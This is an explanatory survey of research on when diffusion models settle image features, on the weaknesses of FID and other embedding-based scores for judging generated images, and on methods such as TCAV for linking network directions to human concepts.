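*Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) defines features without using embeddings. It treats a generator's possible outputs as a mixture of sub-populations, such as brown cats, white cats and dogs. A feature is a set of these sub-populations that a researcher chooses, and an image has the feature if it comes from one of them. For example, "cat" is the set of all cat sub-populations.

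This lets us state precisely which features the forward-backward experiment preserves. Suppose the experiment starts with brown cats. With little noise, the results are still brown cats, and with a lot of noise, they are a random sample of everything the generator can make. At some noise levels in between, they may be cats of all colours. This corresponds to a stage of generation when "cat" is settled but "brown" is not.

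Li and Chen prove when this happens, using two bounds:

- The lower bound is the time at which noisy brown cats become almost indistinguishable from noisy cats in general.
- The upper bound is the last time at which noisy cats are still almost completely distinguishable from everything else.

If *t* lies between the bounds, the experiment turns brown cats into something very close to a random sample of cats. The theorem gives no guarantee if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound.

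The simplest case has bell-shaped groups with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. By time *t*, Li and Chen's forward process has divided the distance between two groups by *e*ᵗ and left their spread unchanged, so groups that start *d* apart are one standard deviation apart at time ln *d*. Suppose that cats of different colours are at most 8 apart, while every cat group is at least 32 from everything else. The main terms of the bounds are then ln 8 ≈ 2.1 and ln 32 ≈ 3.5, so the window lasts ln 4 ≈ 1.4.

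The table shows how well two groups at each distance can be told apart. Each percentage is how often the best possible guess about which group a noisy picture came from would be right if the two groups were equally common.

| Time | Distance between colours | Correct guesses | Distance from cats to the rest | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | almost 100% | 32 | almost 100% |
| 2.1 | 1 | 69% | 4 | 98% |
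| 2.8 | 0.5 | 60% | 2 | 84% |
| 3.5 | 0.25 | 55% | 1 | 69% |

Even in the middle of the window, at 2.8, some information about colour remains and some information about the animal is lost. The figure of 1.4 is therefore only a rough guide. The full bounds also contain smaller terms that depend on the permitted error. With an error parameter of 0.1, the lower bound rises to 4.4 and the upper bound falls below 2.1, so there is no window at these distances.

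The gap has to be much larger for the guarantee to apply. In one of Li and Chen's simulations, four groups lie on a line at −15,100, −14,900, 14,900 and 15,100. The groups in each pair are 200 apart, and the pairs are at least 29,800 apart. The main terms suggest a window of 5.0, and the full bounds with the same error parameter still leave a window of about 0.6, from 7.6 to 8.2. When a point from one group was given this much noise, it ended up in either group of its own pair, as predicted.

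Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, prove a more general result with a shorter argument. The earlier theorem required each sub-population to have a single-peaked shape, and its error could grow with the number of dimensions. The new one has neither limitation, and it also covers language models that write one token at a time. If the groups are nearly indistinguishable and nearly separate in the required senses, with an error parameter ε, the results differ from a random sample of the target group by at most

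ε × (1 + max(1, *W*) / √2)

The difference is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. *W* is the ratio of pictures outside the target group to pictures inside it. If a tenth of all pictures are cats, *W* is 9, and an ε of 0.01 guarantees a difference of at most 0.074. The guarantee is weaker for rarer features.

The two papers use "window" differently. The bounds above enclose a period when "cat" is settled but colour is still open. Li and colleagues define a critical window as the transition itself, when the possible results narrow from a larger group to a smaller one, such as from all cats to brown cats. For two bell-shaped groups, they show that the width of this transition doesn't depend on the number of dimensions or on the distance between the groups, which only determines when the transition happens.

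### Using CLIP to recognise the groups

Nobody knows which sub-population a real picture came from, so an experiment needs a way to recognise the feature. Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023), in *The Journey, Not the Destination*, used a classifier for small pictures and CLIP for larger ones. Their experiment differs slightly from the forward-backward one. They saved the noisy states that a diffusion model passed through while generating a picture, then resumed generation many times from each one. The share of resulting pictures with a given feature shows how far the feature was settled at that step.

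One of the pictures was a horse, from a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The probability that a resumed picture would be classified as a horse rose rapidly between about step 650 and step 500 of 1,000. Other classifiers gave similar results. The researchers also estimated which training pictures pushed the generator towards or away from the final image at each step. Once a horse was nearly certain, even the pictures that pushed hardest away from the final image showed horses. The researchers suggest that the picture was bound to be a horse by then, and that only other features, such as the horse's colour, could still change.

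Georgiev and colleagues tested the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 2 with the prompt "A woman sitting on a unique chair beside a vase". They generated 60 pictures from each saved state and checked whether CLIP's embedding of each picture was closer to its embedding of "white blouse" or "dark blouse". They did the same for other pairs of descriptions. The features appeared at different times, each usually within a short interval. With 60 pictures, a share near one half has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so this method can detect a large jump but can't time it exactly.

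Using CLIP to choose between two descriptions of an image is equivalent to measuring the image's embedding along a reading direction, as is comparing a classifier's scores for zebra and horse. For CLIP, the direction is the difference between the embeddings of the two descriptions, and the threshold is zero. It differs from an arbitrary direction only in that the two descriptions give us a name for it.

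Li and Chen used CLIP in a similar way in forward-backward experiments with Stable Diffusion 2.1. They generated 250 pictures of cars in 500 steps, then added noise up to various times and removed it again. CLIP sorted each picture by background (in a city, on a road or in a field), by colour (black or white, pale, or bright) and by size (big, medium or small). Agreement with the original background fell by 25% between steps 480 and 490, and agreement on size fell by 15% between steps 470 and 490. Agreement on colour fell more gradually, between steps 450 and 470. This suggests that generation, which runs in the opposite direction, settles the background and size before the colour.

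The order is plausible but uncertain, because the labels are not clearly distinct. The prompt was for a brightly coloured car in the middle of an empty street. A car on a city street fits both "in a city" and "on a road", so CLIP could switch labels even if the type of background stayed the same. The boundary between a medium and a big car is similarly unclear.

Li and Chen also tested a simpler property, whether CLIP labels a portrait male or female. They generated 200 portraits of laboratory technicians in 100 steps. Agreement with the original label fell from over 80% to roughly 50% between steps 80 and 84. If a share *q* of all portraits had the label "male", two unrelated portraits would agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is 50% when the labels are evenly split and 82% when nine in ten are male. Agreement of roughly 50% therefore suggests that the noise had removed nearly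 all information about the label, and that the generator produced a fairly even mix. Li and Chen suggest that engineers could make a generator's output more varied by changing only the steps in such a window.

### Unnamed directions and named groups

The main advantage of embeddings is that researchers don't have to guess in advance which features will matter. Sclocchi and colleagues could detect the reuse of low-level content without listing features such as ears, spots or headlights. But they measure similarity layer by layer, and a person can't look for "layer 5" in a picture or ask for more of it. Li and Chen themselves write that classifier embeddings may not be useful to practitioners "unless the embeddings translate into realizable concepts".

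Sub-populations avoid this problem because a person has named them. When agreement on "female" drops sharply between two steps, an engineer knows what has been lost and can check by looking at the pictures. However, the experiment only finds windows for the features on the list. Li and Chen chose theirs by looking at the generated pictures, and they consider it an open problem to find suitable features in varied and complex pictures. They suggest that language models could propose candidates.

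Groups are also less suited to properties that vary continuously, such as color. Li and Chen point out that an orange car should turn red or yellow at lower noise than it turns purple, because orange is closer to red and yellow. Their theorems apply only to clearly separated groups and so can't describe such gradual changes, although Li and Chen think that most features in natural data are continuous. With a value along a direction, a researcher can record how far the car has moved from orange towards red at each *t* without deciding where orange ends.

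The two approaches can be combined by measuring single directions instead of whole layers. For a direction *u*, a researcher could correlate the value of *u* · *f*(*x*) in the original pictures with its value in the new ones, and find when the correlation drops. This would give each direction its own curve without needing a list of concepts. Directions whose correlation drops sharply could then be candidates for naming.

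The results would still depend on which directions the researcher tried. Suppose that "cat" survives up to step 500 and "grass" up to step 700, and that the two vary independently and by equal amounts. The correlation for the "cat" direction would drop from 1 to 0 at step 500. The correlation for the direction halfway between "cat" and "grass" would drop to 0.5 at step 500 and to 0 at step 700. A curve with two drops could therefore reveal a mixture, but not if its parts are settled at the same time, as background and size nearly were in the car pictures.

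## Judging generated images by their classifier embeddings

The forward-backward experiments compare one picture with another. To judge a whole generator, researchers usually embed thousands of its pictures and thousands of real ones, then measure how far apart the two sets of embeddings are. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which uses the 2,048-number embedding of Inception-v3, has been the standard measure since 2017. Researchers treat a lower FID as a sign of a better generator, but this works only to the extent that closeness in the embedding space matches what people see.

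### How FID works

FID describes each collection by its mean embedding *μ* and its covariance matrix *Σ*, which gives the variance along every direction. If *μ*₁ and *Σ*₁ describe the real pictures, and *μ*₂ and *Σ*₂ the generated ones, then

FID = ‖*μ*₁ − *μ*₂‖² + Tr(*Σ*₁ + *Σ*₂ − 2(*Σ*₁*Σ*₂)^½)

The first term is the squared distance between the two means. The second term measures how much the spreads differ. The power of ½ is a matrix square root, and Tr (the trace) adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal.

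With only one dimension, each matrix is a single variance. Suppose the real pictures have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the generated ones have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5:

- The first term is (2 − 2.5)² = 0.25.
- The variances are 1 and 2.25, so the second term is 1 + 2.25 − 2√(1 × 2.25) = 0.25. This is the squared difference between the two standard deviations.
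- The FID is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

If the embeddings vary independently along each coordinate, the full FID is the sum of these one-dimensional values. The FID therefore applies the embedding definition, in which every direction counts, named or not. But directions with a large spread usually count for more, whether or not people notice them. If real pictures have a standard deviation of 5 along some direction and generated ones have 5.5, this adds 0.25 to the FID. If a generator loses all variation along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1, this adds only 0.01, even if that direction tracks something obvious to a viewer.

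Some flaws don't raise the FID. If garbling the text on a street sign doesn't change a picture's embedding, a generator that garbles every sign gets the same FID as one that writes them correctly. A flaw can also change the embeddings without changing their mean or covariance. Suppose the real values along a direction follow a bell curve with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, while half of the generated pictures have a value of 1 and the other half have a value of 3. The generated values also have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so the distance along that direction is zero.

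Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, started from 512 images of random noise and adjusted the pixels until the mean and covariance of their Inception embeddings were close to those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The results still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for a fresh set of real photographs. The small sample exaggerates this gap, because 512 images give a poor estimate of the covariance in 2,048 dimensions, and Chen had fitted the noise images to the reference set's own statistics, including their sampling error.

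A larger test avoids that problem. Chen built artificial embeddings that form two clusters but have the same mean and covariance as the embeddings of real CIFAR pictures. With 2,000 embeddings in each set, the artificial set had an FID of 24.5, almost the same as the 24.3 for a second set of real pictures. A statistical test based on similarities between individual embeddings distinguished the artificial set from the real one in all 20 repetitions. With 25,000 embeddings in each set, both FIDs fell to about 2, so FIDs are comparable only between samples of the same size, usually 50,000.

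### Fringe features

Inception-v3's training favored keeping information in its encoder only if it helps sort images into ImageNet's categories. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) examined how this affects FFHQ, a collection of face photographs. ImageNet has no category for faces or people.

*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* took the statistics of 49,999 StyleGAN2 faces, added one more face, and calculated how sensitive the FID was to changes at each of the 64 positions in Inception's last grid. Averaged over 50,000 pictures, the most sensitive regions were outside the face. In individual pictures, they usually coincided with the object named by Inception's top prediction, such as a seat belt, a suit or a bow tie. In pictures of cats, which have ImageNet classes, unlike faces, the sensitive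 regions matched the animal much better.

The researchers call such poorly fitting responses fringe features. To get a low FID, a generator's images have to trigger them about as often as real photographs do. The researchers therefore tried to lower the FID by matching fringe features alone, without improving any picture. They first selected generated faces so that each category was Inception's top prediction equally often in the real and generated sets. This lowered the FID from 5.30 to 4.70. With CLIP's embeddings instead of Inception's, the same selection lowered the distance by only 0.7%.

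They then generated 250,000 faces, gave each one a weight, and adjusted the weights to minimize the FID. From these, they drew 50,000 faces using the weights as probabilities. The table shows the distance before and after this selection, measured with four encoders. SwAV is a network trained without labels.

| Encoder | Random faces | Selected faces | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66% |
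| ResNet-50 | 6.11 | 3.85 | −37% |
| SwAV | 1.42 | 1.24 | −13% |
| CLIP | 2.76 | 2.64 | −4% |

The researchers found no clear improvement when they looked at the pictures, even though a fall of 66% would normally count as a breakthrough. Faces with very high and very low weights contained visible flaws about equally often. The distance fell most for the two encoders trained on ImageNet labels. The CLIP distance differed by about 40% in another comparison where the quality did visibly differ, which suggests that it doesn't just respond less to any change.

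Inception's class scores account for most of the effect. When the researchers chose the weights by matching those scores instead of the embeddings, the FID still fell to 2.22. More than half of the embedding's dimensions don't affect the scores, so most of the reduction didn't depend on those dimensions.

The same problem can arise by accident. StyleGAN2 and Projected FastGAN are both generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator is trained to make images that a second network, the discriminator, classifies as real, while the discriminator is trained to detect generated images. Projected FastGAN's discriminator is built on an ImageNet classifier. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared versions of the two models with similar FIDs and found that Projected FastGAN's faces were noticeably more distorted. StyleGAN2 had the better CLIP distance, in line with the visible difference.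 The researchers suspect that training with an ImageNet-based discriminator led Projected FastGAN to reproduce ImageNet-like details, which lowered its FID without making the faces more convincing.

### Comparing the scores with human judgements

In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023), Stein, Cresswell and colleagues tested FID against human judgements on a much larger scale, using 41 generators trained on four datasets (CIFAR-10, ImageNet, FFHQ and a collection of bedroom photographs). Over 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 responses. Each time, they saw one picture, either generated or from the training set, and decided whether it was real. The human error rate is the share of wrong answers, and it is higher for more convincing generators.

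Human error rates were highest for diffusion models on every dataset except FFHQ, where diffusion models and GANs were level. But GANs often had lower FIDs. Except on CIFAR-10, the researchers found no strong correlation between human error rates and any of the common scores based on Inception.

Changing the encoder mattered more than changing the formula. For any given encoder, the Fréchet distance ranked the generators almost identically to the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), an alternative that compares embeddings through a polynomial function instead of fitting a bell curve to each set. Distances based on DINOv2, on a large CLIP model, and on MAE (a network trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures) agreed with people much better.

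Stein and colleagues chose DINOv2 partly because of heatmaps like those for FID. CLIP's heatmaps concentrated on the main objects, such as the eyes and lips of a face, while MAE's spread over textures and shapes. DINOv2's covered the whole structure of the picture but still emphasised important objects. A ConvNeXt classifier trained on a larger version of ImageNet with many more categories focused as narrowly as Inception. Stein and colleagues therefore preferred DINOv2 to CLIP and MAE partly because of their judgement about what a good encoder should respond to.

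One objection to the study is that FID also rewards variety, which the human error rate ignores. A generator whose pictures are excellent but all alike would deserve a poor FID. The researchers checked this by measuring the variety within each ImageNet class. GigaGAN, a GAN, had much less realistic variety than most of the diffusion models but a better FID. The researchers also found that people weren't mistaking unusual real photographs for fakes. Copying didn't explain the results either, since they found no pixel-for-pixel copies of training pictures outside CIFAR-10.

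The correlations are still rough because there were only 8 to 13 generators per dataset. The researchers also ran each generator with the settings that gave it the lowest FID, which narrows the range of FIDs and may have weakened their correlation with human judgements.

### Generators trained to lower their FID

For years, researchers lowered FID indirectly, by trying out changes and keeping those that helped. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, trained generators on the distance itself. The difficulty is that a reliable FID takes tens of thousands of pictures, while one training step can handle only about a thousand. Their method keeps running averages of the statistics of generated pictures:

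1. The generator makes 1,024 pictures, and the encoder embeds them.
2. The new statistics enter the running averages with a weight of 0.001, and the old averages keep a weight of 0.999.
3. The program computes the distance between these averages and the statistics of the real pictures.
4. Training adjusts the generator to reduce the distance, treating the old averages as fixed.

With this method, a generator that makes each picture in a single step reached an FID of 0.72 on ImageNet. Real photographs from ImageNet's validation set score 1.68, so by this measure the generated pictures were closer to the training photographs than other real photographs were. The validation photographs don't score zero because two samples of real photographs never have exactly the same statistics.

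People's judgments did not match the FID scores. In a study with 17 participants and 2,929 votes, Yang and colleagues showed pairs of three-by-three grids of pictures and asked which grid looked more faithful. The strongest generator in the study had an FID of 0.77, but participants still preferred real photographs to its pictures more often than not. The training did help, since participants preferred the trained generators to the versions before this training.

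The study used generators trained on three encoders together. Yang and colleagues also trained a smaller generator on one encoder at a time. The table's last column gives a score averaged over six encoders. Lower is better, and real validation photographs score 1.

| Encoders used in training | FID | Six-encoder average |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 10.81 |
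| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 |
| SigLIP 2 | 7.71 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP 2, Inception-v3 and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 |

Training on SigLIP 2 more than doubled the FID, but the researchers thought that objects in the resulting pictures were better structured than objects in the pictures with an FID of 0.81. Their human study did not include this comparison, so it rests on their own inspection and the six-encoder average. FID and the six-encoder average can move in opposite directions during training. When the researchers trained another small generator on Inception alone, its FID fell from 3.71 to 0.76 while its six-encoder average rose from 15.65 to 22.48.

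They also deliberately trained a generator to do well on Inception-based metrics, using a learning rate 100 times their usual one. The pictures had unnatural colours and obvious artefacts, but their FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09. Their Inception Score, which rewards confident and varied class predictions, reached 660, compared with 232 for real photographs. The six-encoder average, however, rose to 50.66, reflecting the damage.

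### Averaging over several encoders

The raw distances from different encoders aren't comparable because their embeddings have different scales. Real validation photographs are 14.19 from the training set in DINOv2's space but 0.04 in MAE's. Yang and colleagues therefore divide each generator's distance by that of the validation photographs for the same encoder. A ratio of 2 means the generated pictures are twice as far from the training set as the real ones. The score in the table is the average of these ratios over Inception-v3, ConvNeXt, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP 2 and CLIP.

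Their best generator has an average of 1.89, made up of these ratios:

| Encoder | Used in training? | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Yes | 0.46 |
| ConvNeXt | No | 0.57 |
| DINOv2 | No | 1.74 |
| MAE | Yes | 0.35 |
| SigLIP 2 | Yes | 2.46 |
| CLIP | No | 5.77 |

CLIP, which was not used in training, gives by far the highest ratio. Ratios below 1 also offset those above 1 in the average. A ratio below 1 means that the generated images are closer to the training set than real photographs are, which is hardly an improvement. If we count every such ratio as 1, the average rises to 2.16.

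Yang and colleagues describe the score as more robust than FID but not as a replacement for human evaluation. The score depends on which encoders they include, and it still compares only means and covariances. They also think some visible flaws are missed by every encoder they tested.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation*, address the problem with means and covariances by using the sliced Wasserstein distance. To compute it, they pick many random directions, sort the real and the generated values along each one, and measure the gaps between values of the same rank. The distance can therefore distinguish a bell curve from two spikes at 1 and 3. As with the Fréchet ratios, they divide each result by the result for real validation photographs, so those photographs score 1.

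To test whether one good encoder would be enough, they trained a generator to match real photographs in DINOv2's space alone. The training used a third kind of distance so that the generator couldn't learn to exploit the one used for scoring. The DINOv2 ratio fell from 1.81 to 1.01, about the level of real photographs. A generated lizard became hard to tell from a photograph, but a typewriter still had implausibly arranged keys.

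Feng and colleagues conclude that no single encoder is enough, but the typewriter example doesn't prove that DINOv2 is insensitive to keyboards. The researchers computed their scores from 16,384 pictures spread over ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so only about 16 showed typewriters. Even if all of those had unusual embeddings, the score for the whole collection would hardly change. Comparing only real and generated typewriters would show whether the embeddings don't reflect the flaw or the other pictures dilute its effect on the score.

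To remedy this, they train the generator on ten encoders at once. At each step, they give the most weight to the encoders on which the generator is furthest from real photographs, and none to those on which it already matches them. They score the result with 14 encoders, including four they didn't use in training. Starting from one of Yang and colleagues' generators, they reduced the average score across all 14 from 2.05 to 1.30. On the four held-out encoders, it fell from 1.98 to 1.54. This smaller gain suggests that part of the improvement was specific to the training encoders, but a real improvement remains.

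PickScore, a model trained to predict which pictures people prefer, provided a further check. It scored the new generator above the old one for 71.2% of matched pairs, and above real photographs for 63.6% of the classes. Since real photographs can score lower than generated ones, PickScore measures something other than realism, perhaps how attractive a picture is. It can't replace a test in which people try to tell the generated pictures from real ones.

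### What recognition leaves out

Adding encoders helps less if they all miss the same things. In *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions*, Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that features trained for recognition share a weakness. A blurred zebra is still labelled a zebra, so training rewards an encoder for ignoring differences in sharpness and texture that people notice at once. Pooling makes small flaws even harder to detect, because it averages the features of a badly drawn hand with those of the rest of the picture.

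Part of their argument is that encoding a picture can't add information about its quality. That is true of any encoding, including theirs, so it doesn't show how much a recognition encoder loses. Reizinger and colleagues could predict properties such as brightness from classifier embeddings, so these encoders keep some information about appearance. The objection is more convincing as a claim about emphasis, because that information may lie along directions that contribute little to the distance.

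Their alternative uses a network trained to compress pictures and reconstruct them. This training favours keeping visible detail. The network turns each picture into 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 4,096. The researchers then compare how often each token and each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in the real and generated sets.

They tested this on HPDv3, a collection of human preferences, using nine generators and a set of real pictures. The rank correlation with human ratings was 0.87 for the token method, 0.78 for a DINO version of FID and 0.65 for FID itself. For example, people rated the generator Kolors second and Stable Diffusion 3 seventh, but FID placed them the other way round. On AGIQA, a collection with six generators, the paper reports correlations of 0.83 for tokens, 0.66 for DINO and 0.77 for FID, but the correlations calculated from its listed scores for each generator are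 only about 0.54, 0.31 and 0.26. The token method ranks first either way, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published correlations suggest.

### Where the scores remain useful

Closeness in one embedding space therefore differs from closeness as a viewer judges it, but a score can be useful without measuring quality in general. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues consider FID dependable for spotting failed training runs and for checking whether a run is still improving. In their experience, it also usually tracks visible quality when researchers adjust the settings of one model. They trust it least for comparing models with different designs or training methods, because one model may happen to reproduce fringe features better. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) points out that automated scores also give researchers a reproducible baseline when they can't run a large human study.

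Even for a single model, the result can depend on the choice of real pictures. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, varied the number of denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 15 to 50. More steps generally improved the pictures according to ImageReward, another model that predicts human preferences. The FID also improved on two collections of faces, but it got worse on ImageNet and two other varied collections. DINOv2 distances and KID depended on the dataset in the same way.

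Lee and Pak explain this by the variety of the real pictures. On the varied collections, FID tracked how much of that variety the generator reproduced, which can shrink even as individual pictures improve. They therefore recommend less varied collections such as FFHQ, the face dataset on which Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that seat belts and bow ties had a large effect on FID. The two findings are compatible, because fringe features mainly distort comparisons between different generators, and Lee and Pak compared settings of a single one. Their result is a reason for caution, but one generator and six datasets are too few to establish a general rule.

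In medicine, realism may not be the goal. Researchers often use generated images of the retina as extra training data for other models. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance*, found that FID and related scores did not agree with how useful such images were for training classification and segmentation models in the cases they examined. Training such a model with the generated images and measuring its performance is a more direct test.

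None of these distances shows what is wrong with a picture. If a generator's FID rises from 3 to 4, the cause could be distorted hands, missing seat belts or a lack of variety. An engineer could break the total down by direction to find where the two collections differ most, but would still have to work out what that direction means.

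## What makes a concept usable by people, and how directions get names

To name a direction, an engineer has to connect it with a concept people already understand. Researchers define concepts in different ways. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) lists definitions of a concept as a feature that people can interpret and that matters for a model's decision, as a notion that natural language can describe (the most common definition), and as a logical predicate from symbolic AI.

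A concept is human-realisable if people can recognise it in new pictures, describe it so that others agree, and check for it or bring it about. This is stricter than requiring only that people can describe it. "Taken on a Tuesday" is a clear description, but nobody can see it in a photograph.

Stripes meet all of these criteria, while a friend's face meets only some. You would recognise the face at once in a new photograph, but you probably couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to find your friend in a crowd, and few people could draw it.

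The conditions also depend on who the people are. An eye specialist can recognise the tiny bulges in blood vessels that indicate diabetic eye disease, while most people would see only a reddish disc. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, uses a weaker condition, counting a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. He notes that the set of such concepts changes over time, since nobody had the concept of a smartphone a hundred years ago.

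### Patterns that people cannot see

Some features predict an image's class well but are invisible to people. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) uses these features to explain adversarial examples, which are pictures with tiny changes that make a classifier mislabel them.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if its value times the label is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive after an adversary has made the most harmful small change to each picture. Suppose a feature is +1 or −1 on the original pictures and matches the label in 90% of them, so the average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the adversary can shift the value by at most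 0.3, the average stays at or above 0.5 and the feature is robust. If the adversary can shift it by 2 on every picture, the average falls to −1.2, and the feature is useful but non-robust.

To find out how much non-robust features contribute, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only those features predicted the right class:

1. They took a training picture, such as a dog, and chose another class, such as "cat".
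2. They changed the pixels very slightly until an ordinary classifier labelled the picture "cat".
3. They gave the picture the label "cat" and added it to the new training set.

To a person, this training set looks mislabelled. The researchers trained new classifiers on it and tested them on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
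|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed pictures, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most convincing, although its numbers are the lowest. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a classifier that learns what dogs look like will call the dogs in the test set cats. Visible features therefore lower the score, so the correct answers must come from patterns that people don't see. In the random version, visible features can give a little information about the new labels.

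In another experiment, the researchers started from one picture and adjusted its pixels until its embedding in an ordinary classifier was close to that of an unrelated picture. The result still looked more like the starting picture. Two pictures can therefore have similar values along every direction even though people see different things in them. This is a serious problem for anyone who names a direction by looking at pictures, because a pattern people can't see can also produce a high value.

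Non-robust features fail the first two conditions for a human-realisable concept, at least for people without tools. With a classifier and suitable software, someone can check for such a feature and even add it to a picture, as Ilyas and colleagues did. They conclude that explanations of a model that relies on these features cannot be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people.

It is less clear that people can't learn to see them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes them as noise-like and meaningless to humans. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some are small patterns that look meaningless alone but are entangled with visible, robust features, which would make them easier to interpret than they seem. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts an experiment in which people guessed which label a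 computer would give to adversarial images and did well above chance for most of the images. But choosing from a list of labels is easier than noticing a pattern unprompted, so this is at best partial recognition.

### Good cues and familiar cues

A cue can be familiar to people without being a good reason for a classification. Freiesleben illustrates this with a network that tells sweaters from shoes. It could use four kinds of cue:

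- **Definitional:** the shape that makes something a sweater.
- **Likely, and used by people:** pleats or shoelaces.
- **Likely, but not used by people:** a fine texture typical of sweaters.
- **Spurious:** a colour or background that goes with sweaters only in this dataset.

Spurious cues are often human-realisable. Freiesleben mentions networks that tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, and anyone can recognise, describe and check for snow. By contrast, the sweater texture is reliable in new photographs, but people don't use it. He concludes that networks may rely on all four kinds, and speculates that people leave many more useful cues unused than they use.

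Even when a cue seems familiar, the network may be responding to something else. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, discusses a network that had apparently learned the concept "airplane" to recognise airfields and hangars. Where we see a plane in a picture, the network could be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Photographs of planes fit both descriptions, so we can't tell from them which is right.

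Räz therefore argues that claiming that a network has learned a concept requires human interpretation. A set of examples covers only some of the things a concept applies to (its extension), and many meanings can fit the same examples. Choosing the best match from a fixed list of concepts doesn't solve the problem, because the right one may not be on the list. He recommends combining methods with different weaknesses and testing them on synthetic pictures. For example, an artificial picture of a barred tube without wings would help distinguish the two descriptions.

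### From a concept to a direction

One way to connect concepts with directions is to start from a concept and look for its direction. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the best-known method, called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV):

1. Collect pictures that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures.
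2. Run both sets through the network and record the output of one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the concept's examples.
4. For each picture of a class, such as "zebra", calculate how fast the class score changes as the layer's output moves along the CAV.
5. Count the share of the pictures for which the score rises. This share is the TCAV score.

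At the final embedding, the calculation in step 4 is a dot product. With the earlier zebra row (1, 0.5), horse row (1, −0.5) and a CAV for stripes of (0.6, 0.8), one step along the CAV raises the zebra score by 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 and the horse score by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. These increases are the same for every picture. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of the effect on each class score separately, so it is 1 for both classes, even though the step raises the zebra score more. In earlier layers the effect can differ between pictures, so the TCAV score can fall between 0 and 1.

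Even a random set of pictures yields a CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times. They keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of InceptionV1, this test removed a misleading result that linked dots to zebras.

The concepts that passed included red for fire engines, stripes for zebras and "female" for aprons. With only 30 pictures per concept, the method also showed that arms mattered more for recognising dumbbells than the other concepts tested. Earlier computer-generated images of what a network associates with dumbbells also showed an arm holding the weight.

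To check TCAV against a known answer, the researchers wrote captions onto pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. A network that relies on captions should do badly on pictures without them, so accuracy on such pictures showed roughly what each network used. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the TCAV scores matched this result. For cucumbers, accuracy on pictures without captions and the TCAV score for the picture both rose as the captions became less reliable.

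Fifty people tried to judge whether the caption or the object was more important to a prediction, using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that affect it. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This is good evidence for TCAV, although a caption and an object are much easier to separate than stripes and fur.

### Detecting a concept without using it

A classifier's accuracy at separating a concept's pictures from random ones is evidence that the network has learned the concept only if the classifier also works on new pictures. Kim and colleagues measured accuracy on pictures they had held back. The training pictures themselves are very easy to separate. A flat boundary can almost always separate sixty points in a 2,048-dimensional space, even if a coin flip decides which side each belongs on. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), all 148 concepts tested were perfectly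 separable on the training pictures, because there were far more dimensions than pictures. Researchers sometimes still treat a successful separation as proof of learning, and *FastCAV* (2025) defines learning a concept as the ability to separate its pictures from random ones in a layer's output.

Accuracy on new pictures shows that the layer contains information about the concept, but the rest of the network may not use it. Suppose the embedding has a third entry that measures brightness, and the readout gives it no weight, so the zebra row is (1, 0.5, 0). The direction (0, 0, 1) detects bright pictures perfectly, yet moving along it does not change the zebra score. Walker and colleagues found a real case in clothing pictures with random tints, where a probe could detect the tint although it was useless for the task.

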